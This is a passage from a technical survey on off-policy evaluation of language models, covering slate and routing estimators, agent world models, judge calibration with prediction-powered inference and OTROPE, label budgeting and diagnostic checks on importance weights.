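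Later work relaxes the assumptions. In *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) add a reward model and prove that their estimator is unbiased under weaker conditions and has lower variance. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the features from the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The learned features outperformed predefined ones on synthetic and real data.

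A developer could easily estimate feature weights for language models by generating thousands of responses from each model and counting how often each feature occurs, without asking anyone to rate them. Finding features that capture everything readers care about is much harder. If the features are length and tone, two models that differ only in accuracy will get the same estimate. More detailed features reduce this bias, but if they identify the exact text, the weights return to their original values.

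### Adding up the parts of a page

A search page is also a single action with many parts. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, call such a set of items a slate. They assume that its expected reward is the sum of contributions from each position, which need not be observed separately. Each contribution depends on the context and the item in that position, but not on the other items.

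If the logging policy fills the $\ell$ positions independently, the estimator replaces the product of the ratios with a sum:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i \left(\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \frac{\pi(s_{ij} \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s_{ij} \mid x_i)} - \ell + 1\right)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the item in position $j$. For example, suppose a page has five positions, each filled uniformly at random from ten possible items, and the target policy always shows the same page. IPS gives a weight of 100,000 to the one page in 100,000 that matches completely and zero to the rest. The new weight is $10m - 4$ for a page with $m$ matching items, so partial matches count too. The average squared weight falls from 100,000 to 46.

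Swaminathan and colleagues tested a self-normalised version on public search data under 40 combinations of policies, page sizes and measures of quality. It beat self-normalised IPS in all of them, though the direct method was often better with very little data. They also used 22,000 records from a real search engine, where neither measure of user satisfaction was additive. The estimator still beat IPS throughout, and it beat the direct method once the sample was moderately large. To know the true values, they restricted the target policy to pages already in the log, so the test doesn't measure how the estimator performs when the policy chooses pages missing from the log.

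*Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* (Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reduces the estimator's error further by choosing the best member of a family of estimators that includes it, much as an optimal baseline improves on IPS. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) drops the assumption that positions don't affect each other and uses the order in which users see the items.

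The slate estimator could suit a chatbot that displays several suggested questions, if users judge each one separately. It doesn't suit sentences, because each token depends on those before it and a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of the others. If ratings were sums of contributions from 500 independently chosen tokens, the average squared weight in the earlier example would be about 6 instead of 148.

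### Evaluating a smaller decision

Often the developer is changing only one choice that the system makes before it writes anything, such as which prompt template to use, which model should answer or whether to search the web. Call this choice $d$. If the logging system chooses $d$ with probability $g_0(d \mid x)$ and the target system with probability $g(d \mid x)$, and both then write the text in the same way, the importance weight is

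$$\frac{g(d \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, d)}{g_0(d \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, d)} = \frac{g(d \mid x)}{g_0(d \mid x)}$$

When the action is the choice of prompt template, the probability of the response text cancels out of the importance weight, however long the response is. If the logged templates were chosen uniformly at random from four, no weight can exceed 4. The cancellation holds only if the models, sampling settings and tools stay the same. A log of four templates also contains no direct evidence about a fifth.

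*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes routing, or choosing a model for each query, in these terms. Suppose half of all queries are easy and half are hard. A strong model and a weak model both satisfy 90% of users on easy queries, but on hard ones the strong model satisfies 60% and the weak model 40%. If the router sends the strong model 80% of the hard queries and 20% of the easy ones, and the weak model the rest, the logged satisfaction rate is 66% for the strong model and 80% for the weak one. Weighting by the router's probabilities recovers the true averages over all queries, which are 75% for the strong model and 65% for the weak one. This works because the router's choice depends only on the logged query, unlike the choices of users who pick their own model.

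*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses benchmark data that includes a performance score and a cost for every candidate model on each prompt. Researchers can use these complete records, which a live service doesn't have, to check what would have happened under any routing policy.

When a system chooses among many prompts, large weights become a problem again. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that selects prompts for writing personalised film descriptions and learns from clicks. Different prompts can produce similar sentences, so a click on one description is also evidence about other prompts that would have produced a similar one. Sharing clicks across prompts reduces variance but adds some bias, and it helped most when there were many candidate prompts. The method trains a policy and doesn't estimate its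 value, but the same idea could be useful for evaluation. It depends on a similarity measure that reflects what users care about, since two nearly identical descriptions can differ in whether they reveal the ending.

### One rating for a whole conversation

Logged conversations become less likely to match the target policy as they get longer. If the logging system chooses uniformly among four options at each of ten turns, and the target policy always makes a particular choice, only about one logged conversation in a million will match all ten choices. *The Replay Gap* warns against reusing the rest of a log after changing the model partway through a task, because the new model would have led to different later steps. Ozolcer and Bae avoided the problem in their health coach study by evaluating each turn separately, which leaves out effects on later turns.

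If people rate every turn, per-decision importance sampling weights each rating only by the choices made so far:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_{ik} \mid h_{ik})}{\pi_0(a_{ik} \mid h_{ik})}\right) r_{it}$$

Here $h_{ik}$ is the history before choice $k$, and $\gamma \le 1$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the example, the first rating has a weight of at most 4, but the last can still have a weight of a million. If the only rating comes at the end, the method offers no advantage.

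Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, try to reconstruct the missing ratings. From each episode and its final score $G$, a neural network estimates a reward $\hat r_t$ for every step, under the condition that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \hat r_t = G$$

Infinitely many sets of rewards satisfy this condition, so the method adds a penalty that favours similar rewards at similar moments. To measure similarity, a second network compresses each moment into a short list of numbers that keeps information about the situation, the system's own rewards and the final human score. The penalty pulls each estimated reward towards $(1-\gamma)$ times the final scores of episodes with similar moments. Standard estimators then use the reconstructed rewards as if people had given them.

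The penalty fits long episodes better than short ones. A constant reward of $(1-\gamma)G$ adds up to $G$ only over an infinitely long episode. Over 12 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds up to 11% of $G$, so the penalty and the condition would conflict.

A more serious concern is that the network estimates each reward from the whole episode, including later steps. Per-decision weights are valid only if a reward doesn't depend on later choices. If the network assigned the entire final score to the first turn, for example, the estimate would use only the first turn's weight and ignore every later difference between the policies. Gao and colleagues prove that per-decision weighting has lower variance under certain conditions, but their proof applies to true rewards, not reconstructed ones.

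The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. The first test involved four people with Parkinson's disease whose implanted devices adjusted electrical stimulation of the brain every two seconds. The final score combined a satisfaction rating (50%), hand speed (25%) and tremor (25%). Each person had six target policies. Clinical sessions totalling more than 100 minutes per policy established each policy's true value.

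The second test used data from 1,288 students in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, a tutoring system let the student work alone, gave hints or showed the solution. The score was the student's improvement between two exams. Logged data from four years was used to evaluate four policies used in the fifth. A third test used simulated dialogues about hidden images, with a model's score in place of human feedback.

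The table compares assigning the whole score to the last step with using reconstructed rewards. Regret is the share of the best policy's value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate. The brain stimulation figures are averages over the four patients.

| Test and estimator | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation, importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
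| Brain stimulation, doubly robust | 1.12 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Tutoring, importance sampling | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| Tutoring, doubly robust | 1.03 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Simulated dialogue, importance sampling | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.64 | 0.08 → 0.00 |
| Simulated dialogue, doubly robust | 0.72 → 0.63 | 0.08 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.01 |

Reconstruction usually reduced the error and always improved the ranking in these comparisons, but it hardly helped to choose the best policy in the two studies with people. In the brain stimulation study there was little to gain, because clinicians had screened the policies and several were about equally good. In the tutoring study, the chosen policy was still about 41% worse than the best. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four policies gives a rank correlation of 0.8, and here the swap probably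 involved the best policy. The true values are also uncertain, since they come from only about 35 students per policy.

### Simulating an agent's environment

Another approach is to simulate what would have happened under the target policy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, do this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Their simulator, called a world model, is trained on logged episodes and represents each observation, such as a web page, as 64 numbers. The target agent reads a translation of these numbers and chooses an action. A diffusion model then generates the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in 50 steps. Other parts of the simulator predict the score and when the episode ends. In most of the tests, the estimate is the average score over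 32 simulated episodes.

This is the direct method applied to whole episodes. It avoids importance weights, which would have been unusable here. The logarithm of an episode's weight reached 18 to 35 in absolute value, and 35 corresponds to a factor of about $10^{15}$. One doubly robust estimate reached $6 \times 10^{20}$, although real scores never exceed 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weighting, because the logging agents ran at temperature 0 and so lacked overlap with most other policies.

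The simulator also steers each observation towards situations in which the target agent's later actions are likely. Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim that with a perfect model of the log, this recovers the target agent's episodes exactly. However, their proof multiplies the probability of a logged episode by the target policy's action probabilities without dividing by the logging policy's. For example, if there is a single choice between two actions, with logging probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives the logging probabilities instead of the target probabilities.

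If the missing factor were restored, the steering term would equal 1 for every observation and have no effect, because the page after a click depends on the click and what came before it, not on which agent clicked. Steering may still compensate for errors in the simulator. Removing it lowered the rank correlation on one task, an online shop, from 0.90 to 0.30.

In the main tests, Liu, Xiong and colleagues made five versions of one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether the simulator could rank them. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how well one could rank the versions by assuming that more random actions always lead to lower scores.

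| Task | True score and estimate, no random actions | True score and estimate, all random | Rank correlation, world model | Rank correlation, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions by searching) | 0.17, 0.51 | 0.07, 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 0.14, 0.59 | 0.02, 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks), first agent | 0.15, 0.55 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
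| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.25, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.07, 0.48 | 0.03, 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The world model never did better than the simple rule, but it beat the standard estimators. Its average correlation across all tests was 0.82, compared with 0.48 for the best of them. However, Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that one of those estimators had reached about 0.9 on every test before they removed its built-in tendency to predict lower scores for more random policies. A sixth test pooled versions of two HotpotQA agents and gave a correlation of 0.81, but even there, much of the variation came from random actions.

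The estimates are far too high to show whether an agent is good enough to use. The second ALFWorld agent never succeeded with fully random actions, yet its estimated score was 0.78. Training repeated successful episodes five times, which may have contributed to the high estimate. The rankings are also unstable. Over five runs with different random seeds, the correlation for that agent ranged from −0.50 to 1.00. The reported 0.80 was obtained only by averaging the estimates across runs before computing the correlation.

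All of these rewards were automatic task scores. Applying the approach to conversations would require simulating what the user types next and how they rate the exchange. If the new model makes people ask different questions or lose patience sooner, the simulator has to predict those reactions from conversations with the old model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest ranking candidates by simulation and then testing the leading ones, or those hardest to tell apart, in the real environment.

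## Scoring new responses with a judge corrected by human labels

Most of the methods so far are meant to evaluate a new policy without running it. That restriction is seldom necessary with a language model, because generating new responses and having a judge score them costs little. Only the human labels are off-policy, because people rated the old model's responses. The remaining problem is how to use those labels to correct the judge's scores.

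### Adding the judge's average error

The simplest correction is prediction-powered inference. Let $\hat q(x,y)$ be the judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The new model writes $N$ responses $\tilde y_j$, and people have rated $m$ responses $y_i$ from the old one. The estimate is the judge's average on the new responses plus its mean error on the rated ones:

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat q(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

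If the judge rated the old model's responses 10 points higher on average than people did, the estimator subtracts 10 points from the new model's average judge score. This is the doubly robust estimator with every importance weight set to 1. Equal weights prevent any single record from dominating the estimate, but they don't adjust for differences between the two models.

To find the resulting bias, let $e = q - \hat q$ be the amount by which people's expected rating exceeds the judge's score. The first term averages $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat q] = V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$, and the second averages $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]$, so

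$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{PPI}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]$$

The estimate is biased whenever the judge's average error differs between the two models, as Xiang and colleagues also prove. Differences in style can cause this. For example, if the judge overrates long answers and the new model writes longer ones, the correction is too small.

A judge with no such preference can still cause a large bias. Suppose people approve of 60% of the old model's responses. The judge approves five in six of the responses people like and half of those they don't, or 70% overall, so the correction is −10 points. People approve of 80% of the new model's responses. At the same rates, the judge approves 76.7% of them, and the corrected estimate is 66.7%. The estimate misses two thirds of the 20-point improvement because the new model writes fewer bad responses for the judge to overrate.

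The correction is also the same for every candidate, because it depends only on the old model's responses. It therefore can't change the judge's ranking of the candidates.

Both problems disappear if people label a random sample of the responses being evaluated, because the two expectations in the bias formula are then equal. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes a careful example. The "judge" was a program that extracted final answers from models' text, and the researchers used human annotations to correct its errors separately for each combination of task, model and set-up. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which deals with search results, calls the corrected estimate provably unbiased, though this guarantee doesn't cover labels that come from another model instead of people. The paper also notes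 that each extra judged example reduces the estimate's variance.

### How many labels a judge saves

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance when both the judge and people answer yes or no, and the labels come from the model being evaluated. If people approve of a share $\theta$ of responses, the judge approves a share $p$, and the two disagree on a share $d$, it simplifies to

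$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - (p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

Scoring more responses with the judge shrinks only the first term. The second term depends on how often the judge and people disagree, and only more human labels or a better judge can reduce it.

This example assumes $\theta = 0.6$, $p = 0.7$, and enough judged responses to make the first term negligible. Human labels alone would need 600 ratings for a standard error of 2 percentage points. The table shows how many human ratings are needed with a judge.

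| Judge and people disagree on | Labels needed with raw verdicts | Labels needed with calibrated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of responses | 225 | 214 |
| 20% | 475 | 399 |
| 30% | 725 | 524 |

When a judge disagrees with human labels 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, using its raw verdicts is worse than ignoring it. Calibration fixes this by replacing each verdict with the share of responses given that verdict that people approved. For that judge, "approve" becomes 0.71 and "disapprove" becomes 0.33. In large samples, adding a calibrated judge is never worse than using human labels alone, but the improvement is modest unless the judge is good.

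Another remedy, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a coefficient estimated from the data:

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI++}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m r_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat q(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat q(x_i,y_i)\right)$$

A weak judge gets a small $\lambda$, so the estimate is roughly the average human label. This is sensible when the labeled responses come from the model being evaluated. If they come from an older model, a small $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards the older model's value.

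### Calibrating on the old model's labels

Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan tested calibrated judges on text of ordinary length in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, they kept the 4,961 for which they could get all the token probabilities. Five policies answered each prompt. The logging policy was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with an unusual system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

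The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The "true" ratings came from GPT-5, which scored every response using the same instructions and cost about 16 times as much. The study measures how well a cheap model can predict an expensive model's ratings. Ratings from two models made by the same company are probably closer to each other than to human ratings, so the results may overstate how well the judge would predict human ratings.

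Landesberg and Narayan calibrate the judge by fitting the non-decreasing function of its score that best predicts the true rating. Suppose responses with scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have true ratings of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The middle two ratings are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their average, 0.65. This preserves the overall mean. The recommended version first combines the judge's score with the response's length, so it can lower the predicted ratings of long answers that the judge overrates.

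The study compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and with five proportions of labelled responses, from 5% to 100%. The table gives averages over all these conditions, but the error figures leave out the misleading policy.

| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| New responses, raw judge scores | 91% | 0.083 |
| New responses, calibrated | 92% | 0.022 |
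| New responses, calibrated with length | 94% | 0.026 |
| Logged responses, SNIPS | 38% | 0.160 |
| Logged responses, IPS with stabilised weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Both, doubly robust with stabilised weights and length | 94% | 0.026 |

Calibration mainly corrected the level of the estimates. The raw judge already ranked 91% of pairs correctly, but its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The five policies make only ten pairs. Four include the misleading policy, which should be easy to rank, and another compares a model with itself under a different seed, so the true order of that pair is a matter of chance. The improvement from 91% to 94% is therefore hard to interpret, but the methods that used only logged responses clearly failed.

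The cheapest setting used 250 labels, all on the logging policy's responses. With about 5,000 prompts, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring every response with GPT-5.

Calibration can work poorly when the new model is much better or worse than the old one, because it pulls predictions towards the old model's average. For the judge that disagrees with people on 30% of responses, the calibrated estimate for the new model is $0.767 \times 0.71 + 0.233 \times 0.33 \approx 63\%$, which is further from the true 80% than the uncalibrated 66.7%.

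An older method from medical testing avoids this error. It assumes that the judge's approval rates for good and bad responses stay the same, and solves for the share of good ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - b}{g - b} = \frac{0.767 - 0.5}{0.833 - 0.5} = 0.80$$

Here $g$ is the share of good responses the judge approves and $b$ is the share of bad responses it approves. The estimate is exact in this example, but dividing by the small number $g - b$ magnifies any error in the three rates.

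Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. When the labelled and test data had the same share of wins, the typical error was 0.004 for calibration and 0.061 for the older method. When they changed the share of wins in the labelled data to 30% or 70% and kept the test data at about 51%, the calibrated estimates were 0.14 too low or too high, while the older method's average bias stayed below 0.007. For a developer who expects a large improvement, this calibration bias is a bigger concern than noise.

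### Auditing the judge on each new model

Landesberg and Narayan's safeguard is an audit in which the developer collects 50 to 200 labels on the new model's responses and tests whether the calibrated judge's mean error on them is zero. Three of the four target policies passed. The misleading policy failed because the judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They report that this policy still ranked last, with a "corrected" value of about 0.48 against about 0.75 for the others. The word "corrected" seems to be a mistake, because if 0.48 were the value after subtracting 0.31, the judge's uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, which would have ranked the worst policy first.

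Landesberg and Narayan repeated the audit on programming problems, where unit tests showed whether each solution worked. The judge, GPT-4o mini, overrated its own solutions by 0.065 after being calibrated on solutions from the larger GPT-4o. They attribute this to the model judging itself. But GPT-4o mini was also weaker than GPT-4o, passing 81% of tests compared with 87%, and calibration tends to overrate weaker models anyway. It is still sensible not to let a model judge itself. For two policies that passed the audit, calibration reduced the typical error from 0.048 to 0.033 with 97 labels and to 0.019 with 244.

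A biased judge can still pass an audit. An audit with $m$ labels has at least an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias is about $2.8\,s/\sqrt{m}$ or larger, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors. For thumbs-up ratings and the calibrated judge with 20% disagreement, $s$ is about 0.4, so an audit with 100 labels would miss a bias of 11 percentage points one time in five. The audit also tests only the mean error, so a judge that overrates code and underrates medical advice could pass because the errors cancel out.

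When a policy fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating with labels from that policy or declining to state its value. They are wary of simply adding the mean error from the audit, because that corrects only the mean. However, a policy's value is itself a mean, so adding the error gives an unbiased estimate if people labelled a random sample. There is therefore little reason to use the audit labels only for a pass-or-fail test.

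### Healthy weights, useless estimates

The logged responses failed for two reasons, one of which was a measurement problem. For the same model with a different seed, the effective sample size (ESS) should have been 100% of the log, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan had recomputed the probabilities through a hosting service, and they blame small inconsistencies in its calculations.

The other reason was that the weights collapsed over long responses. For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, the ESS was below 1%. The researchers tried to stabilise the weights by replacing them with a smooth function of the judge's score. This raised the ESS to between 82% and 99%, but the rankings stayed close to chance.

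An ESS near 100% means that the weights are nearly equal, and with equal weights the estimate is the log's average for any target policy. This probably also explains the small typical error of 0.025. The policies other than the misleading one seem to be about as good as the logging policy, so the log's average is close to right for all of them and can't be used to tell them apart.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a different diagnostic, target-typicality coverage (TTC). It uses surprisal, which is the negative log-probability of a text, here averaged over its tokens. They find the level below which 90% of the target policy's own responses fall, and TTC is the share of logged responses that also fall below it. They advise against relying on logged data when TTC is below 0.70. Their lower bound on the standard error of IPS explains the reasoning:

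$$\text{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \cdot \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{\text{TTC}}} \cdot \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the ratings, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their probability among the typical responses. The fourth column below is calculated from the published TTC figures.

| Target policy | ESS before and after stabilising | TTC | Increase in error from low coverage | Total increase |
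|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26%, 99% | 80% | 1.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Unusual system prompt | 0.6%, 95% | 49% | 1.3 times | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7%, 82% | 19% | 2.1 times | 23.8 times |
| Misleading policy | 0.4%, 85% | 26% | 1.8 times | 37.6 times |

Most of the increase comes from $\chi^2$, which TTC doesn't measure, and little comes from low coverage, which the paper presents as the main cause. The policy with the unusual prompt has the highest TTC of the three altered policies but also the largest total increase. A low TTC is therefore a good reason to abandon the log, but a high TTC isn't enough to show that the log can be trusted. The 0.70 threshold is also based on only four policies, one of which passed.

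Combining the logged data with the new responses in a doubly robust estimator didn't help either. The estimator ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% without the logged data.

### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues use the old ratings differently. Their method, OTROPE, gives more weight to the judge's errors on old responses that resemble the new ones. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method then chooses weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and uses them to correct the judge's average:

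$$\hat V_{\text{OTROPE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat q(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The weights come from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty grows with the distance moved. Each new response must receive a total weight of $1/N$ from the old responses. Because each old response can supply any amount, the best plan takes each new response's weight from the nearest old response. The exact method is therefore nearest-neighbour matching, but the paper uses a smoothed version that is easier to compute.

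For a small example, let the embedding be a single number, the response's length. People have rated old responses of 100, 200 and 500 words, and their ratings differ from the judge's scores by 0, −0.1 and −0.4. The new model writes responses of 180, 450 and 600 words, which the judge scores at 0.80 on average. The nearest old responses have 200, 500 and 500 words, so the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The correction is

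$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-0.4) = -0.30$$

and the estimate is 0.50. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the plain average error, 0.17, and give 0.63. If the judge's error grows steadily with length, as these three ratings suggest, the true value is 0.49.

OTROPE assumes that every kind of response the new model writes has old responses with similar embeddings, and that the judge's error changes gradually as the embedding changes. The second assumption is doubtful when small details matter. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have almost the same embedding, even when the judge is right about one and wrong about the other.

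Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. One part of the error bound shrinks like $m^{-1/d_0}$, where $m$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. They estimate that $d_0$ is between 24 and 29 in their data, so halving that part of the bound would take at least $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many labels. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

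The experiments used real comparisons between models. A policy's value was its win rate against a pool of opponents. On Chatbot Arena, the logging policy was Koala-13B and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On RewardBench 2, a dataset for testing reward models, the logging policy consisted of three open-weight models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of its responses with human-written ones. Each estimate used 1,400 to 1,600 old labels. Five small language models acted as judges, and a neural network learned to combine their verdicts.

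The table gives the mean absolute error. The last row, calculated from the true win rates, gives the number of new human labels on the target that the developer would need to average to get the same expected error as OTROPE.

| | Mixture (RewardBench 2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Arena) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.607 |
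| IPS | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| PPI++ | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Equivalent new labels | 14 | 8 | 49 | 1,500 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, even when a simple majority vote replaced the neural network. With the majority vote, its error for GPT-4 was 0.029. PPI++ did badly on Arena, as expected when the old model is much weaker, because the method moves its estimate towards the old model's value.

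The comparison is less fair to IPS and the doubly robust estimator. The researchers didn't have the token probabilities, so they trained a classifier to distinguish new responses from old ones and calculated the importance weights from its predictions. The results therefore don't show how these methods would perform with exact propensities. The researchers also trained the neural network that combined the judges on the same labels that the estimators used to correct it. This makes the network's errors look too small, a problem the majority vote avoids.

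Each target is effectively one test case. The researchers repeated every estimate ten times, but each repetition drew nearly all the old labels, for example 1,600 out of 1,615, so the repetitions give little evidence of how the method would do on other data. Even with this overlap, OTROPE's error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by 0.077 between repetitions, more than three times its lead over the doubly robust estimator.

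OTROPE's accuracy also depends on the embedding. With simple word counts in place of the neural embedding, the doubly robust estimator tied with OTROPE in one of four Arena tests and beat it in another, with an error of 0.105 against 0.114. Compressing the neural embedding to 64 numbers instead of 128 raised OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076, just below the 0.080 for prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference had the lowest error in a simulation where the new responses differed from the old ones in how varied they were but had the same average.

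Xiang and colleagues checked whether the old responses covered the new ones. On Arena, a new response was about as far from its nearest old response as from its nearest other new one. On RewardBench 2, the nearest old response was nearly six times as far away as the nearest new one. This comparison is only relative, so even on Arena the old responses may be too far from the new ones for the judge to make the same errors on both.

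### When to buy new labels, and how many

For three of the four targets, 50 new labels or fewer would have matched the best method's use of 1,400 or more old ones. At $1 to $10 a label, that costs between $8 and $490. The general comparison is between the bias that old labels may leave and the noise in a small new sample. If the judge's errors have variance $v$ on the new model and the old labels leave a bias of $B$, then new labels are more accurate once their number exceeds

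$$m = \frac{v}{B^2}$$

With $v = 0.16$, as for the calibrated judge with 20% disagreement, a bias of 5 percentage points gives the same mean squared error as an unbiased estimate from 64 new labels, and a bias of 2 points the same as one from 400. So a developer should collect labels on the new model unless there is good evidence that the judge's average error has hardly changed. The best evidence would be audits of several earlier updates of the same kind. Without them, old labels can be used to discard the weakest of many variants, but not to decide which model to release.

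The number of labels needed depends on the decision. With the same judge, it takes about 64 labels to get a standard error of 5 percentage points, and about 400 to get 2 points. If a new model's true win rate against the current one is 55%, an 80% chance of showing that it is better requires about 500 human-labeled direct comparisons with the judge, or 780 without it. Rating the two models separately would take about 1,000 labels on each to detect a 5-point difference in approval.

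Landesberg and Narayan derive how to divide a budget between human labels and judged responses. If a judged response costs $c_s$ and a label costs $c_h$, the best ratio is

$$\frac{m}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_h}}\;\sqrt{\frac{v}{v_s}}$$

where $v_s$ is the variance of the calibrated scores. For the same judge $v_s$ is about 0.08, so with labels at $1 and judged responses at 1 cent, the developer should judge about seven responses for every one that people label. At $10 a label, the ratio is about 22 to one. In their own benchmark, they calculate that the best share of labelled responses was about 17%, well above the 5% in their cheapest setting.

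The old labels are still useful for choosing a judge and fitting its calibration. The new labels supply the correction, so fitting and correcting use separate records. People should label a random sample of the new responses, because selecting those on which the judge seems unsure would bias the plain average of its errors. If nobody can collect new labels, computing both the prediction-powered estimate and OTROPE's is worthwhile. A large gap between them suggests that the judge's error depends on the kind of response, but close agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

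## Checking an estimate before relying on it

Faults in a log don't show in the off-policy estimate itself, but several checks can expose them. It makes sense to start with the checks that use only the importance weights, because a developer can run them before seeing any ratings.

### Six checks, in order

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight near 1 | Wrong propensities, actions missing from the log | Errors that cancel, missing actions that the target policy seldom takes |
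| Effective sample size | Precision lost to unequal weights | Missing actions and bias |
| Largest weights | Estimates that depend on a few ratings | Large weights that happen not to appear |
| Results by subgroup | Problems that disappear in the overall average | Groups nobody thought to examine |
| Sensitivity to clipping | Estimates that depend on where the cap lies | Bias that is the same at every cap |
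| Recovering a known policy's value | Faulty code, propensities or reward models | Problems specific to the target policy |

The average weight should fall within about two standard errors of 1, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the weights divided by $\sqrt n$. With 1,000 refund ratings the standard error is 0.045, so an average between 0.91 and 1.09 is unremarkable. If the log listed reply c's propensity as 0.05 instead of 0.1, the average would be about 1.5. The check requires the raw weights, because self-normalised weights average exactly 1 even when the log is wrong.

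The effective sample size (ESS) can rise when an important reply is missing, so it is of little use without the average weight. A simple way to check how much the estimate depends on the largest weights is to drop the record with the largest weight and recompute. In the ten-record refund log, dropping one of the two records of reply c lowers the IPS estimate from 1.24 to 0.82.

A log can pass all three checks without containing the target policy's best action. Suppose a chatbot's logging policy answers every request with one of two standard replies, chosen with equal probability. The target policy uses the same replies for ordinary requests, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. For fraud reports, which are 2% of requests, it connects the user to a person, which the logging policy never did. Either standard reply satisfies 70% of ordinary users and 20% of those reporting fraud, while a person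 would satisfy 95% of those reporting fraud.

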